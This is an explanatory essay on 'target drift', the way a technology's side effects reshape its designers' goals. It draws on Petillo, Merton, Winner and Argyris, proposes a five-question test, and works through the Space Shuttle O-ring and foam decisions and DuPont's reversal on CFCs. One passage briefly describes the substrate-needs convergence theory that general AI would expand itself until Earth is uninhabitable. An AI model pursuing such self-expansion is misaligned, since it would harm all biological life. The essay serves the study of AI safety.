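# How a technology's side effects change the goals of the people who keep redesigning it

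## The idea and how to recognise it

Most technologies go through many versions. The people in charge release one, watch what it does and decide what to change in the next. Meanwhile the technology changes the world around it, partly in ways nobody planned, and some of those changes alter what the people in charge want. After enough rounds, they may be competently building something that the people who started the project would have rejected. This matters for AI safety because much safety work consists of finding and fixing the ways a system departs from what its developers want, and that work doesn't address changes in what the developers want.

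In an invented example, the founders of a small company make an app that plays rain sounds to help customers sleep better. The app becomes popular, and, as a side effect, many customers can no longer fall asleep without it, so they leave it running all night. Investors notice that listening hours are climbing, and the company hires people to raise them further. Two years later, the staff judge each new version by hours listened and count a customer who learns to sleep without the app as a loss. The engineers have made no mistakes, and each release crashes less often and does what the company asks more precisely.

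The *designer* is the person or organisation that decides what the next version of a system should do, and an *iteration* is one round of building, releasing, observing and revising. The *target* is what the designer currently wants the system to do. *Error* is the gap between what the system does and that target, and *error reduction* means closing the gap without changing the target. A *second-order consequence* is an effect that arises from how people, markets or nature respond to what a system does directly, such as the customers' dependence on the app. *Target drift* is movement of the target away from the original purpose, caused by the system's own effects. An *anchor* is anything that pulls the target back, such as a law, an outside reviewer or a binding pledge. The sleep company had no anchor, and its error fell with every iteration while its target drifted. When a target drifts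 like this, the benefit of error reduction depends on how fast the target moves, and a simple numerical model can make that relationship exact.

### Two views of control

Will Petillo, who writes about AI safety, distinguishes two views of what controlling a technology involves. In "wide-to-narrow" control, a designer understands a domain as a whole, picks a goal within it and builds a system to reach that goal. The system then behaves a little differently from what the designer expected, so it achieves the goal less well than it might. In "narrow-to-wide" control, a designer sees only a small part of reality, focuses on what is relevant to the problem, and builds something whose consequences extend far beyond what the designer tried to think through. Some of those consequences then influence the designer's own motives during later iterations.

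Only side effects that come back to affect the designer can produce target drift. Petillo's second category also includes ordinary harms to outsiders, such as noise or pollution, which may never affect the designer. Thinking harder in advance helps up to a point, but to foresee everything, designers would need a model of the world that included themselves, because their own later choices are among the consequences. Any workable model has to leave things out, and in a closely connected world the resulting errors can compound.

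Petillo's first example is aircraft. Engineers have mostly succeeded in preventing crashes, which is wide-to-narrow control, but they have put much less effort into limiting the harm flying does to everyone else, or into steering jet technology as a whole toward socially useful ends. He thinks it reasonable to assume that the wider effects of jets have in turn influenced engineering, and he mentions development for military use. His second example is the plough, which raised food production, helped bring about the agricultural revolution, and so contributed to dense populations, surpluses held by elites, social stratification and large-scale war. The changed societies had new demands, which drove further invention.

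He offers both as illustrations, not evidence, and says that his point needs no new data, only a different way of looking at familiar information. They would be weak evidence. He names no decision about jets that came out differently because of what earlier jets had done, and the military example may have the order of events backwards, since the first jet aircraft to enter service were fighters, in 1944, years before the first jet airliner. The plough had no continuing designer, so there was nobody whose goals could have changed between the first plough and a later one.

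Petillo uses the distinction to defend a much larger claim, substrate-needs convergence. *Substrate Needs Convergence* describes it as the theory that general AI would evolve toward expanding itself until Earth became uninhabitable for biological life. A reader can accept the two views of control and still reject that theory.

### Older versions of the idea

In 1936 the sociologist Robert Merton published "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action", which examined why deliberate action so often has results that the actor did not expect. He attributed this partly to ignorance and error, and partly to the "imperious immediacy of interest", which is wanting an immediate result so much that one does not consider the other consequences. Petillo's narrow slice of reality is a similar idea. Another passage in the paper is even closer to target drift. Drawing on Max Weber, Merton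 observed that acting on a value can set off processes that change the value. Ascetic Protestants worked hard and spent little because of their beliefs, so they accumulated wealth, which then weakened their asceticism.

Merton later wrote about technology in similar terms. Mars Hill Audio quotes him on how technique turns means into ends, so that know-how becomes valuable for its own sake. The quotation appears in its introduction to an excerpt from *Autonomous Technology*, by the political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), which is the fullest treatment of the theme. Winner calls "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means" "reverse adaptation". He thought that people in advanced technological societies seldom follow the usual picture, in which a person chooses an end, picks a tool, uses it and judges the result by the original end.

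One of his mechanisms works through measurement. American high-school students who wanted to go to college sat multiple-choice tests that a computer marked, and the tests could not score writing. An official of the testing organisation reported that teachers were saying schools would not value writing unless the tests required it. A test score of this kind is a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that is hard to measure. The schools began with education as the goal and used the score to check on it. Once so much depended on the score, students and teachers learned to work for it.

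Winner also described five patterns in the behaviour of large technical organisations. They take control of their markets. They gain influence over the politicians and agencies meant to regulate them. Once they finish their original task, they look for a new one, as he thought NASA was doing after the Moon landings. They cultivate the public needs they serve, and discover crises that require them to expand. Power companies, he noted, were advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy shortage.

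This idea is wider than target drift. In most of the five patterns, an organisation changes its surroundings to suit goals it already has, and only the search for a new mission clearly involves a new goal. Winner said that the patterns were not universal and that the ordinary sequence of ends and means also occurs. He suggested a test, which was to work out how much of the US federal budget or of consumer spending fits each picture, but said that running it was not his purpose. *Autonomous Technology* therefore describes a mechanism well and gives some suggestive cases, but does not estimate how common the mechanism is.

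The management theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön studied this in organisations. According to Psych Safety's *Organizational Learning*, they developed their terms over two books, published in 1974 and 1978. Their best-known example is a thermostat, which Argyris (1982) explains in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*. A thermostat that switches the heating on and off to hold a room at 68 degrees is doing "single-loop" learning, which is error reduction under a fixed instruction. If it could also question whether 68 was the right temperature, it would be doing "double-loop" learning, in which the target itself is deliberately revised.

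Argyris believed that most organisations suppress the double loop, often without noticing. He advised a large newspaper whose top managers treated one another as rivals. They insisted that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would end the rivalry. A year after the change, some errors had gone, but the new financial system hid the harder ones. The managers who had most opposed dealing with the rivalry directly also admitted that it had not eased. The case shows how better error correction can make a question about purposes harder to raise. It is Argyris's own account of his client, though, and *Chris Argyris*, a profile on the education site infed, notes that he and his associates did most of the research on his models of behaviour.

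Target drift fits neither loop. The goals change, as in double-loop learning, yet nobody need ever sit down and question them.

### What can change in a designer

Saying that a technology "changed what its makers wanted" can mean at least four things. The makers' *goals* may change, as when the founders of the sleep company come to care about hours of listening. Their *incentives* may change, as when the founders care about sleep as much as ever but will lose investors if the hours fall. Their *beliefs* about what is safe or good may change, as when a year without complaints makes all-night listening seem harmless. Or *who works there* may change without anyone changing their mind, as when the people who cared most about sleep leave and the company replaces them with people who enjoy raising a metric.

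These four look alike from outside because each can lead to the same next version of the app, but they need different remedies. A fine for harmful design changes incentives but may leave a false belief in place. A good study can correct that belief without changing the incentives investors create. The four also reinforce one another. People who gain from a practice find it easier to believe that it is safe, and a company whose incentives have changed will tend to hire different people.

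Argyris and Schön distinguished the theory of action that people state when asked from the theory that governs what they do. The sleep company may keep promising better sleep on its website for years after its staff have stopped working toward it. It may also adopt a new mission statement without changing what its staff work toward. What designers build and refuse to build is better evidence of their goal than a website or a mission statement.

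*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, an essay on what it means for people to control machines, questions who "the designer" is in the classic stories of inventions that escape their inventors, and whether the inventors' intentions were so innocent to begin with. If the sleep company's founders had planned from the first day to maximise listening, their goal did not drift. The essay also argues that a mature technology's effects are only loosely tied to the people and practices around its origin. Inferring the first designers' purposes from today's effects is therefore risky, and evidence of an original purpose should date from the time of the original design.

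### Five questions to ask of any case

These considerations lead to a test that can go the same way for every case.

1. **What was the original purpose?** Founding documents and early decisions count for more than later recollections, which may have drifted too.
2. **Which effect was unintended?** Winner warned that unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that the original plan seldom contained anything to prevent them. An effect can count as unintended even if somebody could have seen it coming.
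3. **How did it reach the designers?** There has to be a route, such as revenue, complaints, usage data, new staff or a new law.
4. **Which later design choice changed because of it?** The answer should be a particular decision with a date, since a general change of mood is too easy to find.
5. **What else could explain that choice?** A competitor, a shortage of money or a new chief executive might have led to the same decision without any feedback from the product.

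A case needs more than large effects to pass. Winner retells the anthropologist Pertti Pelto's study of Skolt reindeer herders in Finland, who took up the snowmobile in the 1960s to speed their work. The machines let them do the annual roundup in a single operation, so they gave up the winter herding that had kept them close to their animals, and tame reindeer returned to the wild. Herds shrank, many families could not afford to keep up, and a highly egalitarian society became hierarchical almost overnight. But nothing in the story suggests that the snowmobile's manufacturer came to want a different snowmobile, so the case fails at question three.

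The mechanical tomato harvester fits the idea better. *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) describes how researchers at the University of California developed it from the late 1940s onward to cut the cost of picking. It saved roughly five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000, which only big growers could justify. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had been lost. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry, which answers question two. It is also plausible that this concentration influenced the goals of later redesigns, because university research had long tended to favour large agricultural businesses.

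The harvester example fails question four. Newer harvesters had electronic sorters, but Winner does not show that the researchers added them because the small growers had disappeared, and saving on labour would explain them just as well. Breeders also produced a tougher, less tasty tomato that could survive the machine. Altering the fruit to suit the tool is clearly reverse adaptation, but it looks like an ordinary engineering compromise to get the harvester working, and it did not depend on the harvester's effects on society.

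The same questions apply to six better-documented histories: those of the Space Shuttle, the refrigerants known as CFCs, Facebook's News Feed, ChatGPT, the safety pledges of AI companies, and the use of AI in AI research.

### Learning or drift

A designer's goals may change simply because the designer has learned something. Suppose the sleep company discovered that playing sound all night was damaging its customers' hearing, and made every later version switch off after an hour. The app's own effects would have changed the company's goals, and the founders would presumably be glad. A company that could never change its goals couldn't respond to such a discovery.

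Writers on AI have met the same difficulty with human values in general. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* assumes that values are malleable and can change in legitimate and illegitimate ways. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* argues that AI developers have two duties, to ensure that their systems don't cause illegitimate change and to ensure that they don't block legitimate change. The second duty is easy to forget when discussing drift, because anyone who treats the original goal as beyond question will count every improvement to it as a corruption.

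A workable test is whether the original designers would have endorsed the change at the start of the project if they had known everything the later designers know about the system's effects, including how the target came to change. The test assumes they are free of the later designers' pressures, such as investors to satisfy and colleagues hired for their love of growth. The change was learning if they would have approved it and drift if they would have refused. The founders of the sleep company would accept the one-hour limit and reject the pursuit of listening hours.

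We ask the original designers rather than the present ones because the system has changed the present ones, and they will tend to approve of whatever goals they now have. Customers are not obviously better judges, since those who cannot sleep without the app will want it to run all night.

The criterion has weaknesses. It requires guessing what people would have said, founders often disagree among themselves, and the record may be too thin to settle the matter. It also measures faithfulness to a purpose, not whether the purpose was good. If a company set out to sell something harmful, and its founders would have kept selling it knowing all the facts, then a later management that stopped out of shame at the damage would count as having drifted, even though one can welcome the change.

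## The Space Shuttle: safe returns change what counts as safe

The Space Shuttle was a reusable spacecraft that NASA, the US space agency, flew from 1981 to 2011. NASA lost two shuttles, each with seven people on board. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and *Columbia* broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003. Engineers had seen the kind of damage involved in each accident on earlier flights. Those crews had all returned safely, and NASA gradually came to regard the damage as acceptable.

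### The joint and its O-rings

Two solid-fuel boosters supplied most of the thrust at launch. Each was a stack of fuel-filled steel segments, and the edge of one segment slotted into a groove in the next. Two rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around each of these "field joints" to seal it, and putty kept the burning gas away from them. When the motor ignited, the rising pressure would push the primary ring into the gap, with the secondary ring as a backup. Similar rings sealed the joint with the nozzle. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, expected hot gas to touch the rings at all.

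The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986) traces the fault to years before the first flight. In 1977 Thiokol's engineers filled a booster case with water under high pressure and found that the joint opened by up to about 0.05 inches, although their analysis had predicted it would close. An opening joint could pull the metal away from the secondary ring, leaving no backup. Thiokol thought this unimportant. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, disagreed and in January 1979 called the company's position "completely unacceptable", but NASA kept the joint.

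### Damage, a safe return and a new limit

After the second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches, the most they would ever find in a field joint on a recovered booster. Nobody raised it at the top-level review before the next launch.

Further tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that they could not count on the secondary ring once pressure had built up. On 17 December they reclassified the joint as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the vehicle. NASA's requirements did not allow such a part without a waiver, which Michael Weeks, a headquarters official, signed on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth flight. Two other officials told the Rogers Commission that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but Weeks denied this. The waiver is poor evidence that safe returns changed what counted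 as safe, because it was a response to laboratory tests.

The evidence is better from the tenth flight onward. On that flight, in February 1984, hot gas eroded O-rings in a field joint and a nozzle joint. Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring had sealed with 0.095 inches missing. On 30 March NASA's top-level review cleared the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion". NASA was now allowing for erosion, which the original design had not done, with a margin of about five per cent.

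These are the flights with damage to the field joints or, for 51-B, the worst damage to a nozzle joint. The temperatures are joint temperatures at launch.

| Flight | Launch date | Temperature | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-2 | 12 November 1981 | 70°F | Erosion in a field joint |
| 41-B | 3 February 1984 | 57°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint |
| 41-C | 6 April 1984 | 63°F | Heat on a field-joint ring; erosion in a nozzle joint |
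| 41-D | 30 August 1984 | 70°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint |
| 51-C | 24 January 1985 | 53°F | Gas past the primary ring in two field joints; heat on a secondary ring |
| 51-B | 29 April 1985 | 75°F | Primary nozzle ring eroded by 0.171 inches, secondary by 0.032 |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | 75°F | Gas past the primary ring in two field joints |
| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | 58°F | Erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint |
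| 51-L (*Challenger*) | 28 January 1986 | 31°F | Field joint failed |

If nozzle joints are included, heat or gas reached the O-rings on 14 of the 24 flights before the *Challenger* accident. This happened on two of the first nine flights and twelve of the next fifteen.

Part of that increase came from a safety check. Technicians tested each joint by pumping air between the two rings. They raised the pressure because at low pressure the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing. The higher pressure also blew holes in the putty, and jets of hot gas then passed through the holes and hit the ring. As the test pressure for nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. Thiokol and NASA knew about this side effect and kept the higher pressure.

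The coldest flight before *Challenger*, in January 1985, worried the engineers most. Gas got past a primary O-ring in a field joint and blackened the grease behind it. Thiokol told Marshall that low temperature made this more likely and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". An 18-page analysis had shrunk to one page, with no mention of temperature, by the time it reached headquarters. That spring Thiokol measured how quickly a squeezed ring sprang back as the metal moved away. At 100°F it kept contact, at 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not recovered after ten minutes.

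Then, in June, inspectors opened a nozzle joint from the April flight. The primary ring had never sealed, and it had eroded by almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", which required managers to resolve the problem or justify flying with it before each launch. He waived it for all six flights between 29 July 1985 and 12 January 1986, and again for *Challenger*. Mulloy later agreed with a member of the Rogers Commission that when erosion exceeded the expected maximum, he had waived the limit and pointed to the remaining margin.

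The physicist Richard Feynman, who also sat on the inquiry, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette, since NASA accepted more risk because it "got away with it last time". Each safe return gave some evidence about the next launch, but the temperature and the holes in the putty varied between launches, so a safe flight at 75°F was weak evidence about one at 31°F.

### Customers who depended on the schedule

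The Shuttle's success also affected NASA through its customers. NASA had promised "routine and economical" access to space, and the Shuttle had to fly often to be economical. In July 1982 President Reagan made it the main launcher for military and civilian government missions, and commercial satellite owners booked places too. According to the Rogers Commission, the need to honour these bookings became a need to launch a certain number of flights a year, on time.

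One early plan was for the Shuttle to fly every week. By 1985 the goal was 24 flights a year by 1990, with 15 scheduled for 1986. The Shuttle flew twice in 1981, three times in 1982, four in 1983, five in 1984 and nine in 1985. Even nine flights a year strained the programme. Some staff at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more, and before *Challenger*'s last flight technicians took 45 parts from other Shuttles because there were no spares. After the accident, an assessment published by the National Academies put the sustainable rate for the three remaining Shuttles at eight to ten flights a year.

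The schedule kept at least one piece of evidence about the O-rings out of the main readiness review for *Challenger*. NASA held the review on 15 January 1986, while the previous Shuttle was still in orbit, and inspectors found O-ring erosion in that Shuttle's boosters four days later. The Rogers Commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. The pressure on managers came from commitments that NASA itself had made over several years.

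### A new joint and the same way of judging damage

NASA took 32 months to redesign the joint. The new one had a metal lip to stop it opening, a third O-ring and heaters, and it caused no further accidents. NASA also set up a safety office at headquarters. Reagan ended NASA's business of launching private satellites, which weakened one source of pressure to launch. NASA's *Implementation of the Presidential Commission Recommendations* lists this change among the steps that reduced the number of launches the agency had to make.

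The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) nevertheless found that the old practices had returned by the eve of the second accident, including "inadequate concern over deviations from expected performance". This time, the deviation was that insulating foam broke off the Shuttle's large external tank. NASA's specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could hit the spacecraft, but it did so from the first flight, in 1981, after which technicians had to replace more than 300 of *Columbia*'s heat-resistant tiles. Foam came off on more than 80 per cent of the 79 missions for which NASA had usable pictures, and repairing dents in the tiles became ordinary maintenance. The most dangerous pieces came from a foam ramp near the front of the tank, which had lost foam on at least six flights before *Columbia*'s last.

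In October 2002 a piece from that ramp struck a booster. Managers did not classify the strike as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to deal with it before flying again, and the next Shuttle flew in November. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, another piece hit the edge of *Columbia*'s left wing and made a hole that let in hot gas during the return. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board described a "pattern of acceptance" in which NASA tolerated foam problems without enough engineering justification.

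Foam loss began on the first flight, so NASA was learning to tolerate foam loss and damaged O-rings during the same years. The *Challenger* inquiry led NASA to repair the O-ring joint, but the repair could not change how managers judged other damage that had not yet killed anyone. The new safety office might have changed that, but NASA never gave it the direct authority over safety that the inquiry had recommended.

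A customer also came to depend on the Shuttle again, this time the International Space Station. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the station became the main influence on the launch schedule because only the Shuttle could carry many of its remaining parts. Over the preceding decade, the Shuttle budget had also lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power. Not all of these pressures were side effects of the Shuttle. The end of the Cold War had removed much of the political reason for funding human spaceflight, which would have put pressure on the programme's funding however well the Shuttle flew.

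### Shifting standards or managers who overruled engineers

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of this pattern, which she called the "normalization of deviance", in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history volume, summarises her idea as the gradual redefinition of anomalies as normal, together with "structural secrecy", in which the layers of an organisation keep people from learning what others know. On her account, the managers followed accepted procedures rather than breaking rules or gambling with lives, and each decision looked reasonable next to the one before.

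The rival account focuses on the night of 27 January 1986. Freezing weather was forecast, and Thiokol's engineers recommended by telephone that NASA not launch with the rings below 53°F, the lowest ring temperature at any previous launch. Mulloy disputed their reasoning. George Hardy, a senior manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the company's advice. Thiokol's staff left the call to confer, and two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept objecting. Boisjoly testified that a senior executive, Jerald Mason, then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Half an hour later the company recommended launch.

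The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "to accommodate a major customer", NASA. *Power to Explore*, NASA's own history of the Marshall centre, sums up the charge as a failure to prevent a predictable accident.

Much of the testimony supports Vaughan. The engineers had accepted erosion for years too, and Boisjoly said he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions. When the managers asked him to quantify his concern about the cold, he couldn't. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring at 75°F. The people on the call compared only the flights with damage, which showed no clear relation between damage and temperature. Including the undamaged flights would have shown field-joint damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above.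 Neither side had made that comparison, which is more consistent with misjudging the risk than with knowing the odds and launching anyway.

The claim that nobody broke the rules is harder to defend. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Rogers Commission found that it had not done so. Shifting standards also can't explain the whole decision, because the engineers had lived through the same history as the managers and still recommended against launching below 53°F. Vaughan's account explains why the engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when normally they would have had to prove that it was safe, but particular managers imposed that burden and then overruled them.

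The *Columbia* accident makes it less convincing to blame bad individuals, since different people handled a different fault in a similar way. But it isn't an independent test of Vaughan's theory, because she largely wrote the chapter of the *Columbia* report that presents history as a cause of the accident.

### Did NASA's goals change?

The O-ring history does well on all but the last question of the five-question test. The original purpose was cheap, routine spaceflight that did not kill its crews, and a 1977 requirement called for systems that could survive a failure. Nobody planned for safe landings to make damage look harmless, or for paying customers to make a pause in flights so costly. These effects reached managers through inspections, readiness reviews and launch bookings. The acceptance of erosion on 30 March 1984 and the waivers from July 1985 are specific, dated decisions.

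Cost is the main alternative explanation for why NASA accepted a weak joint. NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 chiefly because it was cheap, although its evaluators had ranked the company last of four on design, and Marshall's engineers lost their argument before any Shuttle had flown. Safe returns therefore cannot explain why NASA first tolerated the joint, but they help explain why it went on to tolerate worse damage, because by 1985 reviewers were dismissing erosion as within the range of previous experience.

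Changing a limit in response to tests can be a form of learning, and the tests on cut rings did provide useful information. But the original designers are unlikely to have approved of more flights after a ring had lost almost twice as much material as the calculated maximum. They would have been even less likely to approve a launch at 31°F if they had known what cold did to the rubber. The working standard for the joint loosened over time, though the broader purpose of bringing crews home does not seem to have changed.

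Beliefs about risk changed and, as the bookings accumulated, so did incentives. William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected to the launch had he known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed it, and the launch director said that he would not have launched below 53°F had he known of the recommendation. Both men had reason to say so afterwards. Even so, a single chart of all 24 flights against temperature would plausibly have stopped the launch, which would have required that the people reading it still wanted the crew to live.

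## CFC refrigerants: a harmful side effect that turned their makers around

While safe landings were making NASA less cautious, evidence of harm was making the manufacturers of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, more cautious. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, resisted regulation for about a decade, then supported it, and in 1988 decided to stop making CFCs altogether.

Refrigerators in the 1920s ran on gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, which are toxic and in some cases flammable, and leaks killed people. Chemists at General Motors, led by Thomas Midgley, found that CFCs could do the same job without either danger. At a chemistry meeting in 1930, Midgley breathed in the gas and blew out a candle with it. DuPont sold CFCs under the name Freon, and manufacturers later used them to propel aerosol sprays, make insulating foam and clean electronic parts.

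*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of DuPont's strategy, reports that by the mid-1970s the company had more than half of US CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. It describes CFCs as a billion-dollar-a-year product. DuPont's total sales were about $30 billion a year by the late 1980s, so CFCs brought in at most a few per cent of its revenue.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

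Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. A layer of it in the stratosphere, above most weather, absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and damage crops. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the atmosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a theory of what would happen to them.

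1. CFCs react with almost nothing, so they survive in the lower atmosphere and gradually drift up to the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks a chlorine atom off the CFC molecule.
3. The chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule. This leaves ordinary oxygen and a compound called chlorine monoxide: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom, which frees the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

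The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged, so it can destroy a great many ozone molecules. The stability that made CFCs safe in a kitchen also let them reach the ozone layer intact.

### A promise to stop, and a decade of resistance

DuPont responded with a public promise. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, quotes a June 1975 newspaper advertisement in which the company said that if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". DuPont and other manufacturers also spent $3–5 million on research. DuPont asked Congress and regulators to wait two or three years for better evidence, and warned that industries connected with CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans.

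Customers began to abandon CFCs before the US government acted. In 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using them in its aerosols, and other companies followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The US government then restricted CFCs in aerosols, but European governments rejected that approach. Maxwell and Briscoe report that American manufacturers lost an estimated 20 per cent of the global market. They now had more factories than they needed, and inflation-adjusted CFC prices did not rise for more than a decade.

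In 1979 DuPont was still pointing out that nobody had detected any loss of ozone. This argument had a similar weakness to NASA's reasoning about O-rings. Scientists expected the damage to build up slowly, so finding none in the early years was little evidence that there would be none later.

The next year, after the National Academy of Sciences had predicted a 16 per cent loss of ozone, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed controls on other uses of CFCs. DuPont helped organise a lobbying group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose them. The pressure soon eased, as new Academy reports lowered the forecast to 2–4 per cent and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its scientists had identified several by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive to compete with CFCs.

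### The reversal of 1986 to 1988

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling each spring, much faster than anyone had predicted. Clouds that form in the extreme cold there intensify the chlorine reactions, but at the time researchers were still arguing about whether chlorine was responsible. Even so, the "hole" attracted public attention that a gradual trend never had.

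In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reassessed the risk from CFCs. CFC use in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had grown by more than its use in aerosols had fallen. They found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. The company's assessment recommended holding production at its existing level. Senior managers agreed, and in September DuPont publicly supported international limits.

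A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. DuPont supported the treaty but maintained that current emissions posed no immediate hazard. Soon afterwards, research aircraft detected chlorine monoxide over Antarctica, which was strong evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. In March 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists that included McFarland, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3 per cent, and by up to 6 per cent in winter. McFarland and Steed recommended ending nearly all production. Less than a week later, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

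### Evidence, regulation or profit?

DuPont said it had followed the science. Its critics have pointed to the threat of regulation and the profits it expected from substitutes. Comparing its decisions over time helps separate these explanations.

| Date | Evidence of harm | Expected regulation | Substitutes | DuPont's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | A new theory | US limits on aerosols | None ready to sell | Promised to stop if others proved harm; opposed early rules |
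| 1980 | Forecast of 16% ozone loss | Wider US controls | Too toxic or expensive | Helped to organise opposition |
| Early 1980s | Forecast of 2–4% loss | Little | Too toxic or expensive | Stopped funding research on them |
| 1986 | Unexplained hole; its own forecast of significant loss | Strict US controls, possibly a treaty | Feasible within about five years | Supported international limits |
| 1988 | Measured loss; strong evidence against chlorine | Faster cuts under the treaty | In development | Announced a full phase-out |

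Scientific evidence alone does not explain DuPont's change of position in 1986 well. In 1980 the company had responded to a forecast of serious ozone loss by organising opposition to regulation, and in 1986 scientists still disputed the cause of the Antarctic hole. The 1986 forecast did come from DuPont's own staff, who may have been harder to dismiss than outsiders. Evidence does explain the timing of the 1988 announcement. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the company had already committed itself to substitutes in 1986 and knew that the panel's findings would bring faster regulation.

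Regulation had become more likely by 1986. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for failing to act, and NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* describes a settlement that obliged the agency to decide on domestic CFC production by that year. Steed and the director of the industry alliance believed that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. DuPont had fought a similar threat in 1980. This time, a treaty could also bind its European rivals, and after the losses over aerosols, DuPont had good reason to prefer a treaty to rules that applied only in the United States.

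Profit mattered too. CFCs had become a poor business for DuPont, and it expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much and to face less competition because they were difficult to make. *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995* (Smith, 1998) dates the expiry of the company's CFC patents to the 1940s, so the popular claim that DuPont gave up CFCs because its patents had run out would mean that it waited some forty years to react. A larger problem with the profit explanation is that few customers would pay for substitutes while cheap CFCs were on sale, so the profits depended on regulation. Even with regulation, they were uncertain. Electronics manufacturers, for example, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning their circuit boards, so they no longer needed a similar chemical from DuPont.

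These explanations work best together. The ozone hole made regulation likely, and regulation that covered everyone would make substitutes worth selling. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that science, politics and economic incentives were all necessary, but a single case cannot prove that. Their account of DuPont's motives also relies partly on help from company officials. The prospect of common rules seems to best explain the change in 1986.

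On the five-question test, the case has a clear unintended effect and two dated decisions that followed from it. The change also counts as learning, since chemists looking for a refrigerant that would not poison people would hardly have approved of one that caused skin cancer. DuPont wanted to sell refrigerants at a profit throughout, but its beliefs about the harm and its incentives changed. New leadership is an unlikely explanation, because Smith found that management stayed consistent as the strategy changed. Richard Heckert, the chairman in 1988, had been a senior vice-president in 1976.

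### A slow recovery and a second side effect

In 1990 governments strengthened the treaty to end CFC production by 2000 and set up a fund to help developing countries comply. Countries have now phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat. The ozone layer is recovering much more slowly, because CFCs can stay in the atmosphere for decades or centuries.

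The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme assess the ozone layer's condition every four years. For the 2026 edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) lists a 55-page executive summary and says that the full report will follow at the end of the year. The latest complete edition is from 2022. According to its projections, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports a later estimate from researchers that the Antarctic hole will recover by the 2070s. The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026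 hole was the seventh largest since satellite records began in 1979, mainly because polar winds were unusually strong and persistent.

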